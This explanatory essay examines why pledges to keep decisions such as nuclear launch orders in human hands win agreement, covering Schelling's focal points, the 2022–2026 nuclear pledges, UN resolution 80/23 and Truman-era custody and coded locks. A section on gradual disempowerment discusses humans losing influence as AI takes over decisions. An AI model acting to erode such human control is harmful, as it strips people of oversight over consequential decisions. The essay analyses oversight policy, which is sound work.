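# Decision discreteness and the success of commitments to keep decisions in human hands

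## What it means to reserve a decision for humans

People now use software in decisions they used to make alone, from picking out military targets to estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Governments and legislators have responded by promising that humans will go on making some of these decisions, however capable the machines become. A human-reservation commitment is a pledge, rule or law that a human, not a machine, will make a named kind of decision. Under such commitments, a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024; a person decides whom or what a weapon attacks; and a judge decides a court case, whatever a program has recommended.

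These promises have fared differently. The nuclear one has drawn fairly wide agreement among rival powers. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) began in 2014 and had produced less agreement by 2026. One explanation is that the decisions differ in decision discreteness, the degree to which a decision is one identifiable act, by a known person at a known moment, that settles most of the outcome. Ordering a nuclear strike is a single act, while targeting involves a long chain of steps from sensor to weapon, and there is no clear line between judging and using risk scores or drafting software.

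### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop if an action needs their approval, and on the loop if they can only stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines this distinction in causal terms. With a human in the loop, the process cannot produce a result without that person's contribution, whereas with a human on the loop, it produces a result by default unless the person blocks or changes it.

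The difference is easy to miss because the two arrangements can look almost the same on a screen. Baum and Laux point to neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. If the operator falls asleep, only the level 6 system acts.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't specify how much the human contributes. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine, but they add that a person who approves everything without judgment is not overseeing anything. The label also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Their example is a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver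 could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing, and can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand.

The boundary problem is the difficulty of saying which steps of a process belong to the reserved decision. If a commander approves a mission and the weapon then picks out individual vehicles, one government can truthfully say a human was in the loop and another can truthfully deny it, because the first is referring to the approval of the mission and the second to the choice of each vehicle.

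### The argument and its premises

Written out, the explanation from discreteness has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A promise between parties who distrust each other needs a line that all of them draw in the same place.
2. A decision that consists of a single act supplies such a line, since everyone can point to the act.
3. A decision that consists of many steps does not, since each party can locate "the decision" at a different step.
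4. So promises about single acts tend to find agreement, and promises about processes tend to stall.

The third premise needs two more terms. The final act is the last human step that puts a decision into effect, such as an order, an approval or a signature. An upstream step is anything before it that narrows or shapes the choice, such as a warning, a score, a target list or a draft. When upstream steps determine much of the choice, a promise that covers only the final act reserves very little of the decision for humans. If the promise is extended to upstream steps, there is no obvious limit on which ones it should include.

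The first premise is the easiest to attack, since diplomats often agree on wording because it is vague enough for each delegation to read in its own way. If that were the usual pattern, there would be many promises about many-step processes, all of them vague. The argument therefore has to be about promises definite enough that one party could accuse another of breaking them.

The third premise also needs a limit. Legislators often draw sharp lines through continuous things, as they do with speed limits and voting ages, and nobody expects the number to mark a natural boundary. But a legislature can pick a number and have the police enforce it. Rival states have no such authority above them, so a line between them holds only if they accept it. The argument is therefore stronger for treaties than for domestic law, and a court or parliament could plausibly reserve a decision that diplomats could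 not.

### Why "no gas" held

The reasoning behind the first premise comes from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling wanted to know how enemies who cannot talk freely settle on limits, and he began with puzzles for an informal sample of people. In one puzzle, two players each claimed a share of $100 without communicating, and got their shares only if the claims totaled no more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 claimed $50. In another, players acted as opposing commanders and each drew a line on a map for their troops to occupy, knowing that an overlap or a gap would mean a fight. Fourteen of the 22 players on one side drew the line exactly along a river on the map, as did 14 on the other side. The 15 players who avoided the river drew 14 different lines.

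The map also showed roads, but Schelling explained that players could not use them to coordinate because there were several, and nothing on the map indicated which one the other player would choose. There was only one river. A small sample of people solving puzzles is weak evidence about governments, but the result clearly shows the pattern the discreteness argument depends on, which is that people converge when one candidate differs in kind from the rest and scatter when the candidates differ only in degree.

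Schelling thought the same pull operates when the parties can talk. A negotiator who makes concessions needs a stopping point that the other side will expect. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can drop to 50 and hold there, but if they drop to 49, the other side will assume that more concessions will follow. The argument for stopping at such a point, "If not here, where?", sounds weak but is often enough.

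Schelling's main example from war was poison gas. Germany and the Western Allies did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, and Schelling asked what other rule they could have settled on. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, only from projectiles, or only after a warning. Some of those rules might have made sense, and some might have been fairer in their effect on the war. But unlike "no gas", each left open how much gas could be used, where and in what circumstances, and neither side could be confident that the other would guess the same answers. He applied the same reasoning to the Korean War. Both sides could recognise the difference between atomic and other weapons, whereas a limit on the size of atomic bombs, or on the targets for them, would have been much harder to stabilise.

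His later book *Arms and Influence* (1966) extends this point. If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, it is hard to explain why eleven are not. If a bridge is a legitimate target because it is uniquely important, a second target nearly as important will soon turn up. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces the passages at length.

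The rule "no machine gives the order" is all-or-nothing, like "no gas", while "humans keep adequate control over the use of force" is a matter of degree, like "some gas". Schelling imagined people separately writing out a limit on nuclear weapons, with a prize if all the answers matched, and predicted that only simple, all-or-nothing limits would match. Suppose delegations did the same for an air strike, each writing down the step at which a human must decide. Some would write the choice of target type, others the approval of a target list, the release of the weapon or the last chance to call it off. For a nuclear launch, most would probably write "the order".

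Applying Schelling's argument to AI has weak points. Schelling was explaining tacit limits, the kind enemies reach through their actions in wartime. In the passages on Isegoria, he wrote that tacit bargaining leaves little room for fine print, but that with ample time and legal resources negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Negotiators on AI have had years and lawyers. But Schelling found that simple solutions also won in open negotiations. Governments considered many formulas for funding UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, and settled on a flat 1 per cent of national product, although he conceded that the United States had wanted that formula from the start. So the pull of a simple line probably weakens, but does not disappear, when there is time to write things down.

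A more serious gap is that one side may never learn whether a person or a program gave the other side's orders, because that happens inside a command post. Soldiers do notice when the enemy uses gas, and the fear of retaliation in kind gives each side a reason to hold back. Schelling's reasoning can therefore help explain why states agree on a promise about nuclear orders and why its wording is clear, but it gives much less reason to expect that they will keep it.

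Schelling's discreteness is also a property of the weapon (nuclear or not, gas or not), whereas decision discreteness is a property of the act of deciding. In the nuclear case both the weapon and the decision are discrete, which makes the case hard to interpret. By Schelling's account, in the excerpts on Isegoria, the Korean War did much to set the precedent against nuclear use and confirmed that the choice was really the president's, not just nominally. A pledge to keep nuclear orders in human hands may owe its success as much to that older tradition, or to the other conditions that favour arms control, as to the order being a single act.

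### Five indicators of discreteness

Discreteness is a matter of degree, so comparing cases requires signs that an outsider could look for. Five are useful:

- One authoriser: a single person or office can give the decision effect, and others know which.
- One moment: there is a time before which the matter is open and after which it is closed.
- A record: the act leaves a trace, such as a logged order or a signed judgment, that somebody can check later.
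- Few repetitions: the decision comes up rarely enough for the person to attend to each instance.
- Weight: the final act settles most of the outcome.

The fifth test matters most, because an organisation can meet the others with paperwork. A health ministry's software might draw up a yearly list of hospitals to close, which the minister then signs. This process passes the first four tests, because one person authorises the list at one moment, the decision is recorded, and it happens only once a year. But if the minister would have signed any list the software produced, the choice of hospitals was made before the list reached the minister, and the signature reserved nothing of substance. Anyone can add a final signature to any process, so having one proves little about who makes the decision.

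Without the fifth indicator, discreteness could not explain why one promise succeeded and another stalled. Targeting also ends with somebody or something releasing a weapon, and a state could then make it count as discrete just by requiring a button press.

A person's final decision matters little if changing only the person would not change the outcome, but changing only the earlier steps would. If five different ministers would close the same hospitals, while a different program would have closed others, the minister's approval has little effect on which hospitals close. A minister's agreement with the program's list does not show this on its own, since a careful minister may sign a good list. It also helps to know what information the minister had besides the list, how long the review took, and whether anyone ever sent a list back.

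Baum and Laux draw a further distinction that bears on the first of those questions, between people who use a system alongside their own reasoning and people who think through it. A judge might weigh a risk score together with the facts of the case and legal argument, while a surgeon might see the edges of a tumour only on an augmented-reality overlay. The surgeon could not have formed the same judgment independently. The surgeon is still in the loop, since the operation cannot continue without one, but is poorly placed to catch an error in the overlay. Baum and Laux treat this distinction as a spectrum, and the weight of a final act also varies by degree. Even a nuclear order may carry less weight than one would expect if a leader has only minutes to decide and knows of the attack only through a machine-generated warning.

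### Adopted, precise, kept

People often mean different things when they ask whether a commitment "works". A commitment is adopted when the parties agree to it, precise when it is clear what it covers, and kept when the parties observe it. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on another. All the European participants in the Second World War had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical agents in war, but Schelling, in the text on Isegoria, denied that this in itself explained why gas was not used. He argued that the protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, and the threat of retaliation in kind gave them the reason to keep it.

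A commitment can be narrow, reserving only the decision itself, or broad, also reserving the steps that inform the decision and carry it out. A narrow commitment can be precise and still leave every step leading up to the decision to machines, which may be why states find it easy to sign.

Public records usually show whether a commitment was adopted, and readers can judge its precision from the text. It is much harder to establish whether the commitment was kept, especially if it is a military one, because secrecy covers most of what would count as a breach. When outsiders could not have seen a violation, the absence of a known one is weak evidence that the commitment was kept.

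### Proposals to reserve whole domains

Some writers want to keep far more than single decisions in human hands. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. They expect human influence to decline as AI replaces that labour and thought, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Their proposed remedies include rules that mandate human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in specific domains, and restrict AI ownership of assets or participation in markets. They also suggest cultural norms that favour human agency and taxes on AI-generated revenue.

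If the discreteness argument is right, such rules should be hard to agree on and even harder to define, because they cover a whole domain rather than a specific act. The proposal does not settle which decisions are critical, and the paper's description of government shows why the question is difficult. Politicians ostensibly decide, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Every vote in such a parliament would have a named human, a date and a record, but it would carry little weight.

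Kulveit and colleagues do not expect much from these limits, though for different reasons. Limits cost money, and the more value they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. Companies may hand authority to AI regardless of what the law formally requires, and a country that holds back alone may lose ground to those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such measures will mostly serve as stopgaps while people look for something better, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Because their argument rests on cost and competition, it implies that even a sharply drawn line would be hard to maintain if keeping to it were expensive enough.

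Researchers still dispute the diagnosis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as one of its two main targets, and points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose influence.

The closest thing to a general mandate in existing law is Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Baum and Laux interpret this as requiring a person "on the loop" who is ready and able to intervene, which does not reserve the decisions themselves for humans. Strict reservations have mostly been narrower, each covering one kind of decision. In the United States, for example, state legislators have written separate bills on dismissals, insurance denials and prescriptions.

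## Pledges on the use of nuclear weapons, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, governments have promised about a dozen times to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists such statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. It lists none from Israel or North Korea. The association calls this a "broad but loose consensus". The statements differ mainly in how much of the process leading to a nuclear order they reserve for humans.

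### The allies' formula

In January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had created, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". This commitment is narrow because authorising is the final act, so a state could make it and still automate every step before authorisation.

The first pledges covered more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the British government promised, in its defence AI strategy, to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. That August the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises those three, Russia and China as nuclear powers. They promised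 human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

This wide wording recurs in most of the later Western texts. "Informing" covers earlier steps, such as a warning of attack or a set of strike options, and "executing" covers the actions of the people who carry out the order. The wording applies only to "critical" steps, however, and each government can decide for itself which steps those are. For example, a program might discard radar tracks that it classes as debris before a duty officer sees them. One government could call that step critical, because a wrongly discarded track might be a missile, while another could call it routine filtering and still claim to follow the formula.

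In October 2022 the Biden administration adopted a close variant in its Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of American nuclear policy. The administration promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The Department of Defense had defined "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. That definition fits a launch fairly well but fits "informing" badly, because a warning or an assessment has no single point when someone authorises it. An analyst who passes on a machine's conclusion without reading it is arguably in the loop.

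### A sentence withdrawn in 2023

The wide formula soon met resistance. In February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's ambassador for arms control, presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles for other governments to endorse. It included the allies' nuclear sentence, but the State Department had removed that sentence by November, when 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration.

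Jenkins confirmed the change in remarks quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). She said many governments had welcomed the sentence, but consultations had shown that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". Her department removed the sentence so that it "did not become a stumbling block" to endorsement.

The declaration covered military AI in general, including weapons that choose their own targets, but the nuclear sentence was the part that had to be removed. This is a problem for the discreteness argument. However, the sentence covered more than the launch order, and Jenkins's explanation doesn't make clear whether governments objected to the subject or to the breadth of "informing and executing". If they objected to the breadth, they might have accepted a sentence about the launch order alone.

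Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to let AI control nuclear weapons. He expected agreement on conventional weapons to be "murkier". Before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. At the meeting, Biden announced only that experts from both countries would discuss AI risk and safety. The two leaders made the nuclear pledge a year later.

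### Seoul and the Biden–Xi statement

In September 2024 about 60 of the 100 or so countries at a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) adopted a non-binding Blueprint for Action. They agreed that it was "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in the actions covered by the allies' formula. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed the text. China did not, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported. The organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

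Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is narrow and omits the allies' phrase "informing and executing".

China's position changed more than the two texts show. In the summer of 2024 the White House disclosed that China had refused to commit to keeping decisions about nuclear weapons with humans, according to GZERO Media. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the US National Security Council, said then that autonomous systems should not get near a launch decision and that all countries should commit to this. By the American account, China had refused something close to the narrow principle only months before Xi accepted it.

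### What Congress passed

Unlike a leader's promise, a statute can bind later leaders. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous system that was not under meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

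Congress did pass a softer provision, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It states as US policy that AI should not undermine the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. A positive action is presumably one that somebody has to take, so the phrase puts people in the loop rather than on it. The provision covers carrying out an order but, unlike the executive branch's formula, not the warnings and options that inform the president.

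The 2023 bill's failure is weak evidence against the idea that discreteness helps commitments succeed, since most bills fail for reasons unrelated to their drafting. It does show that having a clearly defined action to restrict was not enough to get a binding rule through Congress, even though a legislature can enforce a limit without a rival country's consent.

### Resolution 80/23

In 2025 Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly. It consulted other delegations from July and presented a draft, numbered L.56, to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Mexican delegate told the committee that the draft had no budgetary implications and created no mechanism or new process, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to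 the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to a commentary by RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore.

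In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", whether or not they use AI, a demand that went beyond the launch decision. These systems, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), are the sensors, communications, plans and procedures through which a state directs its nuclear forces. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to report voluntarily on how they put those policies into practice, as far as national security allowed.

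In the preamble, the Assembly cited the earlier narrow pledge as an affirmation by China and the United States, and urged others to make similar declarations. It cited the wide one as the long-standing policy of France and the United Kingdom, omitting the United States, which had co-written it.

The American, British and French votes seem odd given the three countries' own promises. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three, gives one reason, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. Its next sentence repeats their wide pledge. The Assembly had mentioned benefits, but only in verifying and advancing disarmament. India gave more direct reasons for abstaining (India, 2025). It said that AI could improve NC3, that a whole technology should not be stigmatised, and that states lacked a common understanding of the concepts involved.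 It also said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The three allies probably had reasons for opposing L.56 beyond the one they stated. Under their formula, each government judges which actions are critical. The Assembly's demand is not limited to critical actions, so a government that accepted it would find it harder to argue that a particular piece of warning software fell outside it. The Assembly also framed the matter as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are eliminated. In the same statement, the allies declined to support five other draft resolutions on nuclear weapons, partly because of language they considered incompatible with their security, so some of their opposition to L.56 may have been to disarmament resolutions in general.

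On the same day as the vote on L.56, the Assembly passed a general resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States opposed both, so its vote on L.56 is weak evidence that it objected to the nuclear wording in particular. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained, which suggests that they objected to L.56 because of its nuclear content.

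States that voted for L.56 read it in different ways. Zimbabwe (2025) took it as a demand that nuclear weapons stay under "total and uncompromised human control". The United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records the views of Egypt and Switzerland. Egypt regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition in negotiation and that the nuclear-armed states had still not supported it. Switzerland welcomed the resolution but complained that it did not address what ensuring human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

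Vote counts in the Assembly are a misleading guide to which subject is easier. That day 164 states voted for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, 46 more than voted for the nuclear one. But the autonomous weapons resolution encouraged further exchanges and more work on elements of a possible instrument. It called on no state to accept a limit on its own forces.

### The statements of 2026

The NPT's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, October 2026), so the nuclear statements made around it were national ones. The Trump administration wrote in its report to the conference that the United States would, "in all cases", retain a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. This kept the wide scope of the 2022 review but dropped the phrase "all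 actions critical to". Read literally, the change could make the promise stronger, since it no longer exempts non-critical steps, or weaker, since one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation. France referred to the 2022 working paper.

According to an unofficial machine translation, Russia reported that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under the strict oversight of its top military and political leaders. That sentence does not specify a decision or the steps around it. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Russian officials had already opposed writing more detailed terms, such as "meaningful human control", into international agreements because international law does not define them clearly.

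China's most recent formal text, a November 2025 white paper on arms control, is similarly general. The government said it was essential that humans take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems stay under human control to prevent unauthorised actions.

India stayed close to narrow wording, though its phrasing varied. In February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", which could cover more than use. Nichole Ballawar argues in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026) that this statement and resolution 80/23 share a conviction that human judgment must stay at the core of nuclear decisions. On 19 October 2026 (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026), the Indian member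 of parliament Manish Tewari told the First Committee that he endorsed the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (The Tribune, *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*). The Assembly had put AI in NC3 on the agenda for that session when it adopted resolution 80/23.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither government put this into a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries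 to work together so that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Bessent's version implies the 2024 pledge, since any nuclear strike would be a major military action, but does not mention it. When he brought up nuclear weapons, he was talking about preventing their spread, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

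The last call of 2026 came from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. These states, none of which has nuclear weapons, ended their first review conference on 4 December. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

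### Narrow and wide wording compared

The table lists the main texts by what they reserve. The last column gives the nuclear-armed states that made or endorsed each one.

| Text | What it reserves for humans | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| Joint working paper, 2022 | Decision, informing and execution (wide) | US, UK, France |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Decision, informing and execution (wide) | US |
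| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Decision, informing and execution (wide) | US, UK, France, Pakistan |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Decision (narrow) | US, China |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Decision and execution | US |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Whole NC3 systems (wide) | None |
| US report to NPT conference, 2026 | Decision, informing and execution (wide) | US |
| Russian report to NPT conference, 2026 | Unclear | Russia |
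| Indian statement, October 2026 | Decision (narrow) | India |
| Prohibition treaty parties' call, 2026 | NC3 and early warning (wide) | None |

A state that reserves the steps before and after a decision for humans also reserves the decision itself. Counted this way, six nuclear-armed states have accepted that a human must decide on nuclear use. Four of them accepted the wide formula, while China and India accepted only the narrower one. None of the six supported either text about whole systems.

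This fits the discreteness argument, but it would fit almost any other theory too, since a promise that requires less will usually attract at least as many takers as one that requires more. The argument's distinctive prediction is about where rivals will settle. There are many possible positions between the narrow and wide wordings, such as the order plus its transmission, or the order plus a human check on any warning of attack. Biden and Xi reserved only the decision for humans, while Congress, which had no rival to persuade, picked an intermediate position in section 1638. Schelling's reasoning would lead one to expect this pattern, but the evidence includes only one agreement between rivals.

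China's behaviour in 2024 is the most direct comparison, since it stayed out of a wide text in September and accepted a narrow one in November, but the two texts differed in more than wording. The Carnegie Endowment scholar Tong Zhao told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged, and that it was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set standards. The September text came from the Seoul summit, which had "responsible" in its name. The November text was a statement by two presidents that treated China as an equal, which may have mattered more to Beijing than the absence of the word "informing". If China had indeed rejected the narrow principle that summer, something other than the discreteness of the act changed its mind.

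The two agreements between American and Chinese leaders are a better test because they involve the same countries. The 2024 agreement covered one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and the leaders affirmed a clear sentence that the General Assembly later quoted. The 2026 agreement covered military decisions in general, and its outcome was one minister's oral account, which didn't specify which decisions were "major". The agreement with the wider scope was less precise, as the argument predicts. But the American president had also changed, and VOA reported that Trump opposes anything that might "control or stifle" AI, so the vagueness may simply reflect his preferences.

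### Definitions and compliance

The nuclear pledges are popular but not very precise. The Arms Control Association reports that there are no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for using AI tools in nuclear operations. The major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. The closest equivalent in 2026 was a three-day informal exchange on military AI in general, held in Geneva in June. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

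The Biden–Xi statement is worded narrowly, so a state could let software detect an apparent attack, judge its size and rank the possible responses, and still honour the statement as long as a leader made the choice. Wider wording covers that software, but the parties have no shared test for when using it breaks the promise. Negotiators were therefore able to agree on a sentence because it reserved a single act for humans and left out the earlier steps, which AI is most likely to affect.

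The two wordings also differ in what it would take to break them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there has been no occasion for a machine to give the order in place of a leader. A government could prepare to break the narrow pledge by building a system able to launch without a leader's order, but it would have every reason to keep the system secret. The wide pledge applies every day, because crews and analysts process warnings continuously. A government could breach it in peacetime by letting a program do work that the government itself had called critical, and outsiders would be no more likely to find out about this than about a secret launch system. The voluntary reporting that the General Assembly urged in resolution 80/23 would have given them some information, though only what each government chose to disclose.

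## How the order to use nuclear weapons became a single act

The narrow pledges treat the use of nuclear weapons as one decision by one leader, but the United States did not use the bomb that way in 1945. American officials established that arrangement later, in stages, and for some years they also secretly loosened it.

### The orders of 1945

On 25 July 1945 General Thomas Handy, the acting chief of staff of the US Army, ordered General Carl Spaatz to begin atomic attacks on Japan. Spaatz's airmen were to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and more bombs on the same cities as soon as the project staff had them ready. Handy's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* cites the approval of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and mentions the president only as someone who could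 release information about the weapon.

The bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August therefore required no new decision. The historian Alex Wellerstein pointed out on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy (2020), that staff on the Pacific island of Tinian made some of the choices behind its timing without consulting the president or the cabinet.

Historians disagree about President Harry Truman's part in the atomic bombings. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, questions whether Truman made a decision at all. In his view, the bombings resulted from many smaller choices and assumptions going back to late 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, described Truman's part as "noninterference". Truman agreed with Stimson to spare Kyoto, and wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein takes this as an honest misunderstanding about Hiroshima, but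 says that most scholars do not. He also told Will Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no contemporaneous evidence that Truman saw the strike order, although most historians assume he did.

The older view, that Truman made the decision, is still common. The US Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, written by staff historians, states that Truman "of course" gave the ultimate authorisation. Peter Kuznick, a critic of the bombings, also holds that Truman authorised them, and *A Momentous Rush to Judgment* (DeSantis, 1985) treats the choice as Truman's own. Kuznick and DeSantis both wrote before Wellerstein's book appeared, so neither is responding to it. Truman himself said, in a speech he drafted in December 1945, that he had made the decision at Potsdam, the Allied conference near Berlin.

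There is little written evidence of a presidential order, though. At Potsdam, Truman wrote a note telling Stimson to "release when ready", which the biographer David McCullough took as approval of the bombing. Bruce Hunt argues on the history site Not Even Past that the note approved a press release, and Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, describes it the same way.

If Wellerstein is right, Truman was at most on the loop in July 1945, since the bombing would go ahead unless he stopped it. The older view is that he approved it aloud, which would put him in the loop, but nobody can say when he did so. That makes it hard to treat nuclear use as one identifiable act.

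On 10 August Groves reported to Marshall that the next bomb would be ready ahead of schedule, for use within about a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memo that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing, because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. This reversed the default, so that no bomb would be dropped unless the president said so. The evidence for this order is Marshall's handwritten note and the diary of Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary. Wellerstein trusts the diary but concedes that the circumstances of Marshall's reply are unclear.

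Truman reportedly reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons because he was appalled by what the weapon did, not because the decision was already a single act. Reserving it began to make it one. The wish for control may therefore be partly a cause of discreteness, as well as a result of it.

### Custody and coded locks

Truman's rule worked only as long as officers obeyed it. Congress added a physical barrier in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave custody of the bombs to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The air force had the aircraft and the crews, so a general who wanted to use a bomb needed the president to order the commission to hand one over. In 1948 the National Security Council stated in writing that the decision to use atomic weapons belonged to the president.

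The military pressed for custody of nuclear weapons, and Truman resisted until 1951, when he transferred a small number during the Korean War. According to Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein sees the transfer as part of an unspoken bargain in which Truman gave the military some bombs as he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, and the military accepted civilian control in return. Truman kept sole authority to order the weapons' use. Ross finds the book less explicit about how far later presidents followed Truman's example.

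Later presidents moved most of the stockpile into military hands, so custody no longer guaranteed much. Coded locks called permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code, made up for part of the loss. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, when allied forces were already handling some of those weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), dates the development of these locks to the 1980s, which is too late.

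The locks on nuclear weapons protect against a rogue officer or a thief. The president cannot fire the weapons directly, because military command posts hold the codes that unlock them. The card that a president carries only proves to the officer on the line that the caller is the president. So the "single act" is an order that other people must accept, encode and carry out.

The arrangement also varies by country. Su and colleagues describe how in India only a political council can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council advises it. The authority therefore rests with a single body, but its members decide collectively.

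### When presidents gave the authority away

Concentrating the decision in one person creates a weakness. If a surprise attack killed the president and cut communications, there might be nobody left to order retaliation, and an enemy who knew this might be tempted to attack.

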